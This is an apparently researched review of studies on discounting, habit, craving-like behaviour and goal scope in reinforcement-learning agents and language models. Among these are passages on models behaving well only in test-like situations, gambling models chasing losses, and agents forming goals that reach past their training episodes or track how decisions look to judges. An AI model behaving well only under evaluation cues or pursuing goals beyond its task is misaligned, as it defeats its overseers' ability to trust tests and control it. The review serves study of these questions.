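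In the newer results on money, models are much more patient than people, which doesn't fit simple imitation of human choosers. But training text includes finance textbooks as well as stories of temptation, and the standard advice in a textbook is to compare the offer with a market interest rate. A model that continues text in the style of a textbook would be expected to show discount rates around 5%. The extrapolation explanation therefore remains possible, even where a model's choices don't look human.

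The answers don't show whether the model will act patiently in its own work. A coding agent could advise a shop to invest in a redesign and still choose a quick patch itself. *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one attempt to connect stated preferences with behaviour. Offering models an outcome they had ranked highly did not improve their performance on a task. As a reader suggested in the comments, the models may already have been doing as well as they could. To test an agent's own patience, researchers could give it a slow but thorough set of software checks and see what it gives up to avoid waiting for them.

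### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows that reinforcement learning caused a model's discounting, because a finished model reflects every stage of its training. No published study appears to have measured one model's time preferences before and after reinforcement learning, or compared copies of a model that differ only in the discount factor used in training.

Cook and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models impatient, because users like direct answers without many follow-up questions. This is plausible, but a preference for finishing conversations quickly may not carry over to choices about money.

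In the job-search results, the closest thing to a comparison before and after reinforcement learning is between Phi 4 Reasoning and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, which received additional reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the paper's regression estimates, Plus had a γ of about 0.46 in the employment version of the task, and Phi 4 Reasoning had 0.55. In the financial asset version, Plus had the higher γ, at 0.46 compared with 0.35. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates, and fewer than half of the lowest accepted wages for either model matched any discount factor. Cook and colleagues also did not set out to compare the two models, so the results are not good evidence that reinforcement learning changed the model's patience.

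Researchers have already run similar experiments on other preferences. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) finds that models' attitudes to risk are more consistent after the later stages of training than before them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used further training to give a model a chosen attitude to risk, but also found that models' risk preferences shifted with the wording of the prompt. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked how models balanced competing values in conversation as reinforcement learning progressed.

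*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training four models on reasoning problems, both with the discount factor γ at 1, meaning no discounting, and with a lower γ. Discounting shortened the answers while largely preserving accuracy, but when γ was too low, the models favoured short answers even when they were wrong. The researchers measured length and accuracy, but they could also have given the models a questionnaire about money and a task with a real delay to see whether either result changed with γ.

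A lower γ also shortens the model's written reasoning, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that written reasoning can itself make a model more or less patient. If the discounted copy chose sooner rewards, it might have learned to care less about delayed rewards, or it might just have reasoned less before choosing. Giving every copy the same amount of reasoning would help separate these explanations.

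## Do trained agents form habits?

Suppose a coding agent trained with a low discount factor (γ) keeps choosing quick patches. It may give little weight to later savings, or a familiar error message may automatically trigger the patch, in which case promising larger savings next year would make no difference. A devaluation test could show whether the patch is a habit, if researchers can find a way to run one on an agent.

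### Learners that pass or fail by construction

We can work out in advance how simple learners would behave in a 2017 experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues, which Carvalho and colleagues describe. In a simplified version, the learner chooses between two buttons. The left button leads through a red door to room A, which holds $10, and the right button leads through a blue door to room B, which holds $1. Once the learner prefers the left button, the experimenter moves it to the doors and either swaps the money between the rooms or swaps which room each door leads to. The learner explores from the doors onwards without seeing the buttons, then returns and chooses a button without feedback. After either change, the right button leads to the $10, so the learner should press it.

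The table shows what the left and right buttons are worth to three kinds of learner:

| What the learner stores | At first | After the money swaps | After the rooms swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value for each button | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| The room each button ends in, and each room's reward | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Each step of the route, and each room's reward | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

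The learner in the top row fails both tests, just as the model-free agent failed in the maze with the emptied box. The planner in the bottom row passes both. The learner in the middle row uses the successor representation, which can pass an ordinary devaluation test without planning but fails when the rooms swap. People adjusted to both changes but did better when only the rewards had changed, so they may combine planning with the successor representation.

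Engineers can also build an agent that shifts from planning to habit as it trains. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, gave a simulated robot in a T-shaped maze two systems for forming intentions. The habit system computes an intention from what the robot sees. The goal system searches for an intention that should lead to a chosen view, such as the left exit. The robot acts on an average of the two intentions, each weighted by 1/σ², where σ is that intention's uncertainty. If σ is 0.1 for the habit and 0.2 for the goal, the weights are 100 and 25, so habit has 80% of the influence. If more practice halves the habit's σ, its share rises to 94%.

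The robots learned to leave by the left exit for a reward of 1,000. The researchers then made that exit worthless and switched the robots' goal to the right exit. Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training shifted clearly towards the right exit in their next two attempts, while those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps shifted less. Some set off to the left before turning round.

This resembles what Adams found in overtrained rats, but the researchers had built in the two systems that produced it. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* takes a similar approach with a simulated lever, and Bao and colleagues took their animated characters' habits from studies of people. To find out whether ordinary training produces habits, researchers need agents that weren't designed to have them.

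### Planning in networks trained without a model

Most trained agents are neural networks, which have no table of values to inspect. A network labeled "model-free" could still learn to predict consequences if doing so earned more reward, so we can't infer from the label how it chooses.

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries activity over from one step to the next, on many rounds of the two-step task. They then froze its weights, so it could adapt only through its activity. The network kept adjusting to new rewards, and after rare transitions it chose as a model-based player would. But as Akam, Costa and Dayan had pointed out, a player can produce this pattern without planning, so the network's choices alone could not show whether it was planning.

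In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead studied the internal workings of a trained agent's network. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. It can't pull a box back, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

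The researchers guessed that a plan might record, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if either will happen. They trained probes to read both directions from the network's activity at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, and the directions they found usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the routes became better predictions of what it would later do. In some puzzles, the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

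To test whether the agent used this plan, Bush and colleagues changed it. They made 200 puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the activity at squares along the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent now solved between 90% and 99% of the puzzles by the long route, depending on the layer they changed. With random patterns of similar size, it did so about 30% of the time. Redirecting a box was harder and succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

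This is strong evidence that model-free training can produce a planner, but how often it does so is less clear. Each patch of activity in this network corresponds to a square of the board, which probably makes planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

The experiment also doesn't show that the agent would pass a devaluation test. The agent plans how to get boxes onto targets, but the researchers never made the targets worthless. An agent might plan a new route every time and still pursue an outcome that is no longer rewarded.

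### Goals that outlast the training that produced them

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an agent's learned goal when it is then trained on a different one. Their agents saw mazes as images. They received a reward of 1 for reaching an object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. After 3 million steps, most agents trained for another 3 million, usually with a different object as the goal. The researchers then put each of 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, including colours and shapes no agent had trained on.

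Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent picks the first over the second and the second over the third 73% of the time each, and the first over the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

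After the second stage, agents still favoured features of the first object, even features the second object lacked. For example, an agent trained on diamonds and then on crosses would still tend to favour diamonds over shapes it had never trained on.

For now, this behavior seems better described as a persisting goal than as a habit, since the agents reached these objects by varied routes and ranked them consistently. The agent is clearly not repeating a fixed series of turns, because every maze is new. But it might have learned to approach anything that looks like a diamond, whatever it expects to get there. The experiment can't rule this out because the diamonds never lost their value. In second stages where the new goal was the only object, the agent never encountered a diamond, so it couldn't learn that diamonds were no longer rewarded.

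A devaluation test could go further. Researchers could train the agent in short episodes that start beside a diamond and penalize touching it, then return it to ordinary mazes with its weights frozen. If the agent walked up to each diamond and turned away only at the last moment, it would be relying on values stored for each position. If it steered away from diamonds from the start, that would suggest its approach depends on their value, but the result would be ambiguous. A network uses the same weights for many situations, so training beside the diamond could also change the agent's choices elsewhere in the maze without any planning.

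Brown and Young also found that when the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. This resembles the blocking that Kamin found in rats, and it could matter for time preferences. Suppose engineers first reward a coding agent for passing today's tests, and later for repairs that both pass the tests and last. The agent already values passing tests, so it might learn to care little about whether repairs last. Reversing the two stages could give a different result, since Brown and Young found that training order can change an agent's final preferences considerably. They worked with small agents in mazes, and a language model may behave differently.

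### Repetition and narrow triggers in language models

Language models sometimes become repetitive during reinforcement learning. In 2025 Zihan Wang and colleagues, who developed the agent training system RAGEN, described an "echo trap". Their agents kept repeating reasoning patterns that had earned reward earlier, until their attempts were nearly alike and learning broke down.

The equal credit that Zhang describes helps explain this, because a stock phrase in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Once the attempts are alike, they tend to get the same score. When they do, none is above or below the average, so comparing them provides no signal for changing the behaviour.

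The echo trap looks like habit, but the agent may be repeating its reasoning because that is still the best way it has found to earn reward. Only a devaluation test could distinguish between these two explanations.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes a different sort of rigidity. When Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases that resembled a test of misbehaviour, the models did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour, even in very different situations.

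Good behaviour that appears only in familiar, test-like situations seems to depend on a cue, which is half of the definition of habit. The other half is that the behaviour continues even when its outcome has lost its value. The audits measured whether the behaviour appeared in new situations, which doesn't test this. An agent that chose every action for its outcome could still fail them, because it might not recognise that the same outcome was at stake.

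### When the task changes and the action doesn't

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a devaluation test in language agents. They used three simulated environments, for household chores, science experiments and online shopping. In one experiment, they stopped agents partway through a job, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and invited them to act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81% of its responses in the household environment, 37% in the science environment and 95% in the shopping environment. In the household environment, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as when it was standing at a cupboard with an object in hand, but 29% of the time when it still had something to choose, such as where to take the object.

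Acting without a known goal could just be a reasonable guess. The second experiment is more informative because it gave the agents a clear new goal that made the old action wrong. An agent might be on a product page where the recorded action was to select blue, but the task now asked for red. Liu and colleagues tested seven models on 458 such cases before and during training on recorded examples of successful behaviour. They measured how often each model still took the old action:

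| Model and environment | Before training | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, household | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Ministral-8B, household | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| Ministral-8B, science | 2.2% | 8.6% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, shop | 10.0% | 10.3% | 8.6% |

Of the 21 combinations of model and environment, only the one in the last row had a lower rate after 800 updates than before training. As training went on, the models also attended less to the task description and more to their current observations.

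The recorded examples may explain why. The task and the action match in each one, so a model can often predict the action from the situation without using the task. Dickinson similarly attributed habits in rats to a lost link between action and outcome.

This looks like habit in several ways. The situation seems to trigger the action, which persists when it no longer serves the goal and becomes more persistent with training. The agents also got no feedback during the test. Misreading the new task does not seem to explain every case, since one model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Learning the answer format probably explains some of the increase in repetition, because Liu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as not repeating the action, but it is less likely to explain the continued increase after the first 20 updates.

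The comparison with rats is loose. A rat learns by earning pellets, while most of these models learned by imitation. Liu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on only one model, Qwen3-4B, which also repeated the old action more often by the end of training. They also changed the instruction, whereas a devaluation test keeps the task the same and changes what its outcome is worth. Even after full training, the models repeated the old action less than half the time in 20 of the 21 combinations.

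Liu and colleagues also reduced the problem by adding a penalty during training. Their method measures how much better a model predicts a recorded response when given the right task than when given a similar but different one, and applies the penalty if this difference falls below its starting value. With the penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action less often, and its average success on unfamiliar types of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Comparing against random tasks instead did little to raise success, perhaps because the recorded response was already unlikely under an unrelated task. If coding agents choose quick patches out of something like habit, showing them similar errors in jobs with different aims may help more than changing γ.

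Raising the stakes is another way to test whether actions depend on outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each model worked from two prompts that differed only in what success would bring, such as saving lives in one country or another, and judges compared the results without knowing which prompt had produced which. It reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. Like the similar test described on LessWrong, this isn't evidence of habit, because the models may already have been doing their best.

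### The machine devaluation experiment

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed an experiment that follows the animal studies more closely. Two initially identical agents learn to earn rewards by responding to cues, but one trains for much longer than the other. The researchers then make an outcome worthless, either silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agents. Finally, they present the cues again without feedback and see whether each agent still responds.

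Schulz and Scheuber designed the experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, weak goal-directed control and excess habit. For an agent that keeps responding, the explanations predict different results:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training length | Ignores devaluation after brief and long training alike | Ignores devaluation only after long training |
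| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | Agent still ignores devaluation | Agent responds to devaluation again |

Most language models are never shown the reward that changes their weights, so running this experiment on one requires an outcome that the agent can observe. Suppose that when a yellow screen appears, the command "scan" produces a blue voucher, which the agent can redeem for a reward of 1, and the command "wait" earns 0.2. For silent devaluation, researchers could run episodes in which the agent already holds a blue voucher and redeeming it earns nothing. They would first check that the agent had stopped redeeming vouchers, just as experimenters check that a rat refuses the pellets. Then they would show the yellow screen with the weights frozen. A goal-directed agent should choose "wait", while an agent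 with a habit should still choose "scan".

The extra episodes might disturb the agent's behaviour. A second copy could go through the same episodes with a green voucher unrelated to scanning. If both copies scanned less afterwards, the cause would be the extra training rather than the blue voucher's lost value.

Even a clear result would not rule out the extrapolation explanation, since a model may have read that long practice makes people ignore devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore add a told copy, but they consider silencing the most informative test because it changes the network while keeping the input the same. But silencing requires a separate pathway from cue to response, which current networks may not have.

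No published study appears to have run this experiment. The Sokoban agent might be a better first subject than a language model, since its training included no text about habits and researchers already know which patterns in its activity encode its plan. They could train copies for different lengths of time, make one target worthless, and then suppress the plan. If only the copies trained longer still pushed boxes to the worthless target, something other than the plan would be causing that behavior.

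## Do trained agents show anything like craving?

An agent could also keep moving boxes to a worthless target because seeing the target makes the agent want it. A trained agent would show evidence of craving if a cue drew it more strongly than the outcome's learned value would predict, and neither habit nor impatience could explain the difference.

### A test borrowed from rats

Researchers could adapt the experiment in which a signal for free sugar made rats on amphetamine press a lever much more. Suppose a coding agent learns that the command "scan" earns a voucher worth 1 and that finishing a repair earns 1.5. Separately, it learns that a blue banner means a free voucher is coming. It then chooses between scanning and repairing, sometimes with the banner on the screen. An agent that only compares learned values will choose the repair every time. If the tested agent scans when the banner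 appears, the banner has led it to choose something it values less.

Habit wouldn't explain this, because the agent never practised scanning under the banner. Neither would steep discounting, because the banner doesn't change when the rewards arrive, and an impatient agent would scan without it too. Researchers could check further by replacing the voucher with a different reward of 1 that arrives just as soon. An impatient agent should find the new reward as tempting as the voucher, but a craving for vouchers should not extend to it.

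The hardest alternative to rule out is that the agent is making a sensible inference. It may take the banner as a sign that scanning brings more reward than usual, so researchers would have to show that its reward predictions hadn't changed.

### Agents never trained on text

Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained small neural networks to move around simple grids. One setting at a time produced behaviour resembling each of seven psychological disorders. For impulsivity, the setting was the discount factor (γ). The agent was in a corridor with a reward of 0.5 about three steps away and a reward of 1 about nine steps away. For addiction, the setting was a bonus for being on a "drug" tile in the corner opposite the goal. The bonus did not shrink with repetition. The table shows averages over ten training runs:

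| | Untreated | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor (γ) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Choices of the near reward | 46% | 61% | 56% | 100% | 94% |
| Drug bonus | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Time on the drug tile | 0% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 76% |

The set-up largely determines both results. In the corridor, the two rewards are equally good when

0.5γ³ = γ⁹, which gives γ = 0.5^(1/6) ≈ 0.89.

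Below that value, the near reward is the better choice, and the agents almost always took it. At a γ of 0.99, the far reward is worth 0.91 and the near one 0.49, but the agents still took the near reward almost half of the time. Some of these choices must come from incomplete learning, so how often an agent takes the near reward is an imperfect measure of its discounting, even when we know its γ.

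The agents stayed on the drug tile because staying there earned more reward. At a γ of 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 at each of 100 steps is worth about 3.2, more than three times a single goal reward of 1. Nothing suggests that anything beyond the tile's learned value kept them there. Prasad bases the bonus on Redish's model of addiction, but in that model the drug produces a prediction error that learning can never cancel. Prasad's bonus is an ordinary reward, so the agent can learn to predict it, and the tile's value stops rising.

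Prasad calls these effects *induced* and uses them only to check that each setting works. The more interesting results are those nobody wrote into the reward. Prasad trained the most severely affected agents further with the setting back to normal, in five runs for each disorder. Without the bonus, time on the drug tile fell to zero, while agents that kept the bonus still spent 68% of their time there. The impulsive agents did not recover, and never chose the far reward even with γ restored.

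Prasad argues that because the agent still receives the near reward, it never goes far enough to discover that the other one is now better. The agent resembles a person whose stored values preserve an old time preference. An engineer who trained an agent with a low γ might therefore have to do more than raise γ later. When Prasad temporarily penalised the safe alternative for agents that had learned to avoid a threatening route, their use of the threatening route rose from 20% to at least 90%. Temporarily penalising the near reward might similarly lead an agent to try the other one.

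The agents' quick recovery from the drug tile also looks unlike human craving, which can outlast long abstinence. But the agents had further training in which the tile gave no reward, and animals also stop responding under those conditions. It would be stronger evidence of craving if the agents rushed back to the tile at the first sign that the bonus had returned.

Impatience can also hide an agent's attraction to something. Agents rewarded for approaching lava died in 70% to 82% of attempts, but none died when Prasad also lowered the discount factor, γ. Reaching the lava took several steps, and the short-sighted agents did not complete them.

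*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied agents with something closer to bodily needs. Their task was to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need grew at every step and fell when the agent met it. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward for relief was the drop in total need. Each need started at 0.5 and the total was the sum of their squares, so an agent could never earn more than 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 from relief in one episode.

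Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset every need to zero. The best strategy was to press it once or twice and then solve the task, for a return of at least 1.46. With the button, only 2 of 80 agents learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The other 78 earned about 0.7, almost all of it from relief.

Craving probably doesn't explain why these agents lost half of their reward, because their actions remained close to random. An agent choosing randomly among its seven actions would press the button 14% of the time, and these agents pressed it between 6% and 27% of the time, depending on the training settings. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, not that they learned to prefer the button. When each press reduced the reward by 0.1, all 20 agents in that test solved the task.

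In separate runs without the button, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again. This earned them reward by relieving one need, but the other two grew, and where needs grew fastest the agents ended up with a negative return. Metoyer had predicted that making the agents more short-sighted, by lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95, would nearly eliminate the behaviour, but it appeared in 7 of 10 runs at each value.

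This comes closer to craving, but a technical detail of training seems to have caused it. The behaviour never appeared when Metoyer turned off a step that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience. It also didn't last in a second task, where by the end none of the 80 agents was still doing it instead of solving the task.

### Reward signals inside language models

Craving is hard to distinguish from poor learning by behaviour alone, so some researchers look for reward signals inside the network. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* describes "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", the latter encoding prediction errors. A neuron here is one number in a layer's activity. To find the value neurons, the researchers trained a probe to predict from a layer's activity whether the model would eventually answer correctly. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting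 with those it weighted least, and its predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the neurons left. They found the dopamine neurons the same way, using only paragraphs where the chance of success had changed by more than 0.3.

They also silenced the top 1% of value neurons in a model with 7 billion weights, one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 2 cut the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, while silencing a random 1% resulted in 77.0%. Doing it in layer 5 cut accuracy to 1.2%. Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 had little effect on questions that only required recalling a fact.

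The researchers describe this as preliminary evidence. They have not established that a probe trained on different answers would pick out the same neurons. The chosen neurons may also overlap with those that have unusually large activity, which could make silencing them harmful whatever they encode. One of their own comparisons gives some reason for concern, because silencing 1% of layer 3 cut accuracy to 48.2% when they chose neurons by a standard method that takes the size of the activity into account.

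Even if the neurons do encode reward, a readable prediction error is not a signal of wanting, because a network can register that things went better than expected without pursuing anything more strongly. Rats without dopamine stopped seeking food, but a language model that can no longer solve maths problems has lost an ability, and its lower score doesn't show whether its motivation changed. Using the dopamine neurons to pick the best of four possible next paragraphs did improve accuracy, to an average of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. But a separate search program did the picking, so this doesn't show that the models themselves use the signal.

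Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects signals like these. In an experiment that Williams reviews, they trained a small language model to navigate a maze described in text. Each tile had one of three emojis, which brought a reward, a penalty or a tiny penalty. The researchers compared the model's activity when it reached good and bad tiles to find a direction in the network that runs roughly from bad to good.

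The direction also responded to success and failure on unrelated tasks, such as maths questions. Steering towards the bad end made the model less confident, more likely to refuse requests and prone to loops of self-correction. Steering had the same effects on a copy that had not been trained on the maze, so the training apparently attached the new tiles to a direction that already existed. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov interpret the direction as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals.

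Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, using a maze in which an unavoidable wind carried the agent to a tile worth +15 or −15. In some runs the agent learned three steps in advance where the wind would take it, and in others it had no warning. Either way, a message afterwards gave the change in score. If the direction measured only how good the outcome was, the warning should not have affected the readout.

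A direction fitted to the network's activity ranked a good outcome above a bad one 83% of the time in runs with a warning, but only 58% of the time in runs without one. Guessing would give 50%. Changing the message from a number to a sentence had much less effect than including a warning. When Li and colleagues edited the transcript so that the warning named the other outcome, the ranking reversed, even though the agent still landed on the same tile.

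A prediction error would also depend on warnings, but it should be larger without a warning. Here, good and bad outcomes were easier to distinguish when the agent had been warned. The direction seems to carry a memory of good or bad news, mixed with other information about the maze.

Some of the results bear on discounting, but they give at most a hint of it inside the network. In three of the four models that had not trained on the maze, the gap between good and bad readings grew as the announced event approached, and a discount of 0.95 per step fitted the growth better than a constant gap did. The gap shrank in the fourth model and showed no clear trend in a maze-trained copy of one of the first three.

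Li and colleagues also tested whether the direction drives behaviour. Steering along it changed 3.8% of the agent's moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions. Warning the agent of a bad outcome changed about 41%. Before maze training, removing the direction had almost no effect on the difference between the agent's behaviour after good and bad warnings, so the agent barely relied on it. After maze training, removing it at three layers reduced that difference by 19%. Reinforcement learning had made the agent depend more on a value-related signal, which is one thing a craving would need. However, the agent was responding to accurate warnings, and there was no evidence that it responded more strongly than they justified.

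Williams criticizes this research more generally. Pleasure and displeasure normally lead an animal to seek more or less of something, but a signal that affects a model's confidence or tone needn't have that effect. A chess player can keep track of a worsening position without feeling anything about it. Even if the signal did represent liking, it wouldn't be evidence of wanting.

Gilg and colleagues (2026) found the best candidate for a signal that drives choice, a direction in a model's activations that tracks which tasks the model prefers. Steering along this direction could make the model pick a task it would normally reject. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger model. The preferences also changed with the character the model was playing.

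Ren and colleagues (2026) tested something more like a drug. They designed images that models would prefer as strongly as possible, called them "euphorics", and put one behind one of four doors. Over repeated turns, the models settled on that door. Williams points out that the images are very attractive stimuli, whereas a drug acts on the brain directly. The models' choices are also consistent with an ordinary preference, since each model picked the image it ranked highest.

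Williams proposes a *painkiller test* to find out whether a model acts to change its own internal state. The model gets three buttons without knowing what they do. One raises activity along a supposed pleasure direction, one lowers it and one does nothing. If the direction works like pleasure, the model should return to the button that raises activity, especially when activity starts low. The model must choose without writing anything between choices, because it might otherwise react to the tone of its own text. To test for craving, researchers could pair a symbol with the button that raises activity, then check whether the symbol makes the model press that button even when another choice is worth more.

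### Models at the slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to addiction in its subject matter. Six language models each started with $100 and could bet on a slot machine or stop. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the average return on $1 was 90 cents and the best choice was not to play. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 to $100.

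With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they chose their own bets, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games. Larger bets can explain part of this difference, so Lee and colleagues ran another version with three of the models. One group of games required the maximum bet every time, while the other allowed any bet up to the same maximum. Bankruptcy rates were still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the models could choose.

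They then tested one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to find out which part of the freedom mattered:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The stake is always $70 | 2% |
| The model picks a stake of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model picks a new stake each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The model usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could revise the stake. Lee and colleagues conclude that the dangerous moment is the decision after a loss, when a gambler may try to win the money back. In the main experiment, models that chose their own bets raised the share of their balance at stake by 58% after a single loss. With a fixed $10 bet, the share rose by about 10% because the balance had shrunk.

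In a second game with several losing investments, asking models to set their own goals roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. The models also tended to raise those goals during play.

Lee and colleagues say that "addiction-like" describes a pattern of behaviour and isn't a claim that the models experience craving or withdrawal. The pattern doesn't look like impatience, because each bet pays out immediately and stopping doesn't earn a larger reward later. It could come from misjudging the odds, a taste for risk, or imitation of the many accounts of gamblers chasing losses in the training text. Including an example of a player who keeps raising their bets in the prompt made bankruptcy more common in only one of six comparisons, but the models could still be imitating text from their training.

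The prompts may also have encouraged gambling. One of five optional passages concerned hidden patterns in the game, which gives a player a reason to continue. Schulz and Scheuber's audit of psychiatric claims about machines noted this problem. Both kinds of game used the passage equally often, so it can't account for the whole difference between fixed and chosen bets, but it could have made the difference larger. The test with three models and equal maximum bets included it in every game. The investment game didn't use the passage, so the effect of setting goals doesn't depend on it. Telling the models to maximise the expected value of their bets reduced the difference between fixed and chosen bets, which suggests that at least part of the problem was how the models understood the task.

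Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two of the models. They subtracted the average activity before cautious bets from the average before bold ones, controlling for the balance and the round. Adding the resulting pattern made both models bet a larger share of their money, and removing it made them bet less. Adding a different pattern, which their probe used to predict how aggressively the model would bet, had no effect on the bets, so a signal that predicts risky behaviour need not produce it.

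The pattern that changed the bets may reflect a general readiness to gamble rather than a response to a particular cue. To test for craving, researchers could show a symbol with every win, then show it before some later decisions while keeping the odds and the model's balance the same. An arbitrary symbol would be better than flashing lights or the sound of coins, because the models' training data probably describes how those affect gamblers.

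## Does training make an agent care about what happens after its task ends?

A craving would draw an agent to something readily available. An agent might also pursue outcomes that come after its task ends, when training can no longer reward it for them. The coding agent's score depends on today's tests, so what happens to the shop's payments next month can't change it. Whether the agent tries to protect those payments anyway depends on the scope of its goals, which the training discount doesn't determine.

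### The incentivised episode

Engineers usually call the unit they score, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, an episode. Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode* and distinguishes it from the *incentivised episode*, the period after an action in which training directly pushes the agent to care about the consequences. The agent gets less reward if it ignores consequences within that period, but not if it ignores later ones. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can depend on anything after July 1, so the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, though it may be much shorter.

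*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. An episode needn't match a single transcript. If an agent repairs some software and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in its own work, the repair and the review are different episodes. If several agents earn a joint reward, their transcripts form a single episode.

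Treating too short a unit as an episode, such as a single token in pre-training, can also mislead. The model gets a separate score for each token it predicts, but it reuses its computations on earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. Carlsmith notes that training therefore favours computations that help only with later tokens.

### Not rewarded for caring, or trained not to care

Suppose the coding agent can leave a note explaining the payment software to whichever agent works on it tomorrow. Four attempts at today's repair all pass the tests and score 1, and two of them include the note. Each score equals the average, so the update neither strengthens nor weakens note-writing. The note may well help tomorrow, but tomorrow's rewards are used to update only the actions taken tomorrow. And if all of tomorrow's attempts start with the note, it raises their scores and their average equally,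 so it doesn't change how any attempt compares with the average.

In this case, training neither rewards the agent for caring about tomorrow nor trains it not to care. That changes if the note's extra text carries a penalty of 0.1. Attempts with the note then score 0.9 and the others score 1, so the average is 0.95 if half the attempts include the note. Because attempts with the note score below average, each update makes the agent a little less likely to write it. The agent might stop caring about tomorrow, or it might still care but stop writing notes when they reduce its reward.

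If caring about what happens after an episode doesn't reduce the reward an agent earns during it, the agent's goal can extend far past the episode. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time, and both goals might score well. He compares this to human evolution. Some people try to influence what happens in a trillion years, even though evolution can't have selected them for effects that far in the future. The comparison shows that such goals are possible, but not how often training would produce them.

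Even month-long episodes give an agent no direct reason to care about the following year. Carlsmith still suspects that training on long episodes makes an agent more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because it gets used to reasoning about distant consequences. He admits that this is partly a hazy intuition.

Engineers may also try to give an agent long-term goals on purpose. If they want it to raise a company's profits over a year, they can't wait a year after every attempt, so they might reward decisions that look likely to raise profits, much as MONA's overseer does. The agent could then learn to care about next year's profits, or only about how its decisions look to the person judging them.

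### A game in which cooperation pays off later

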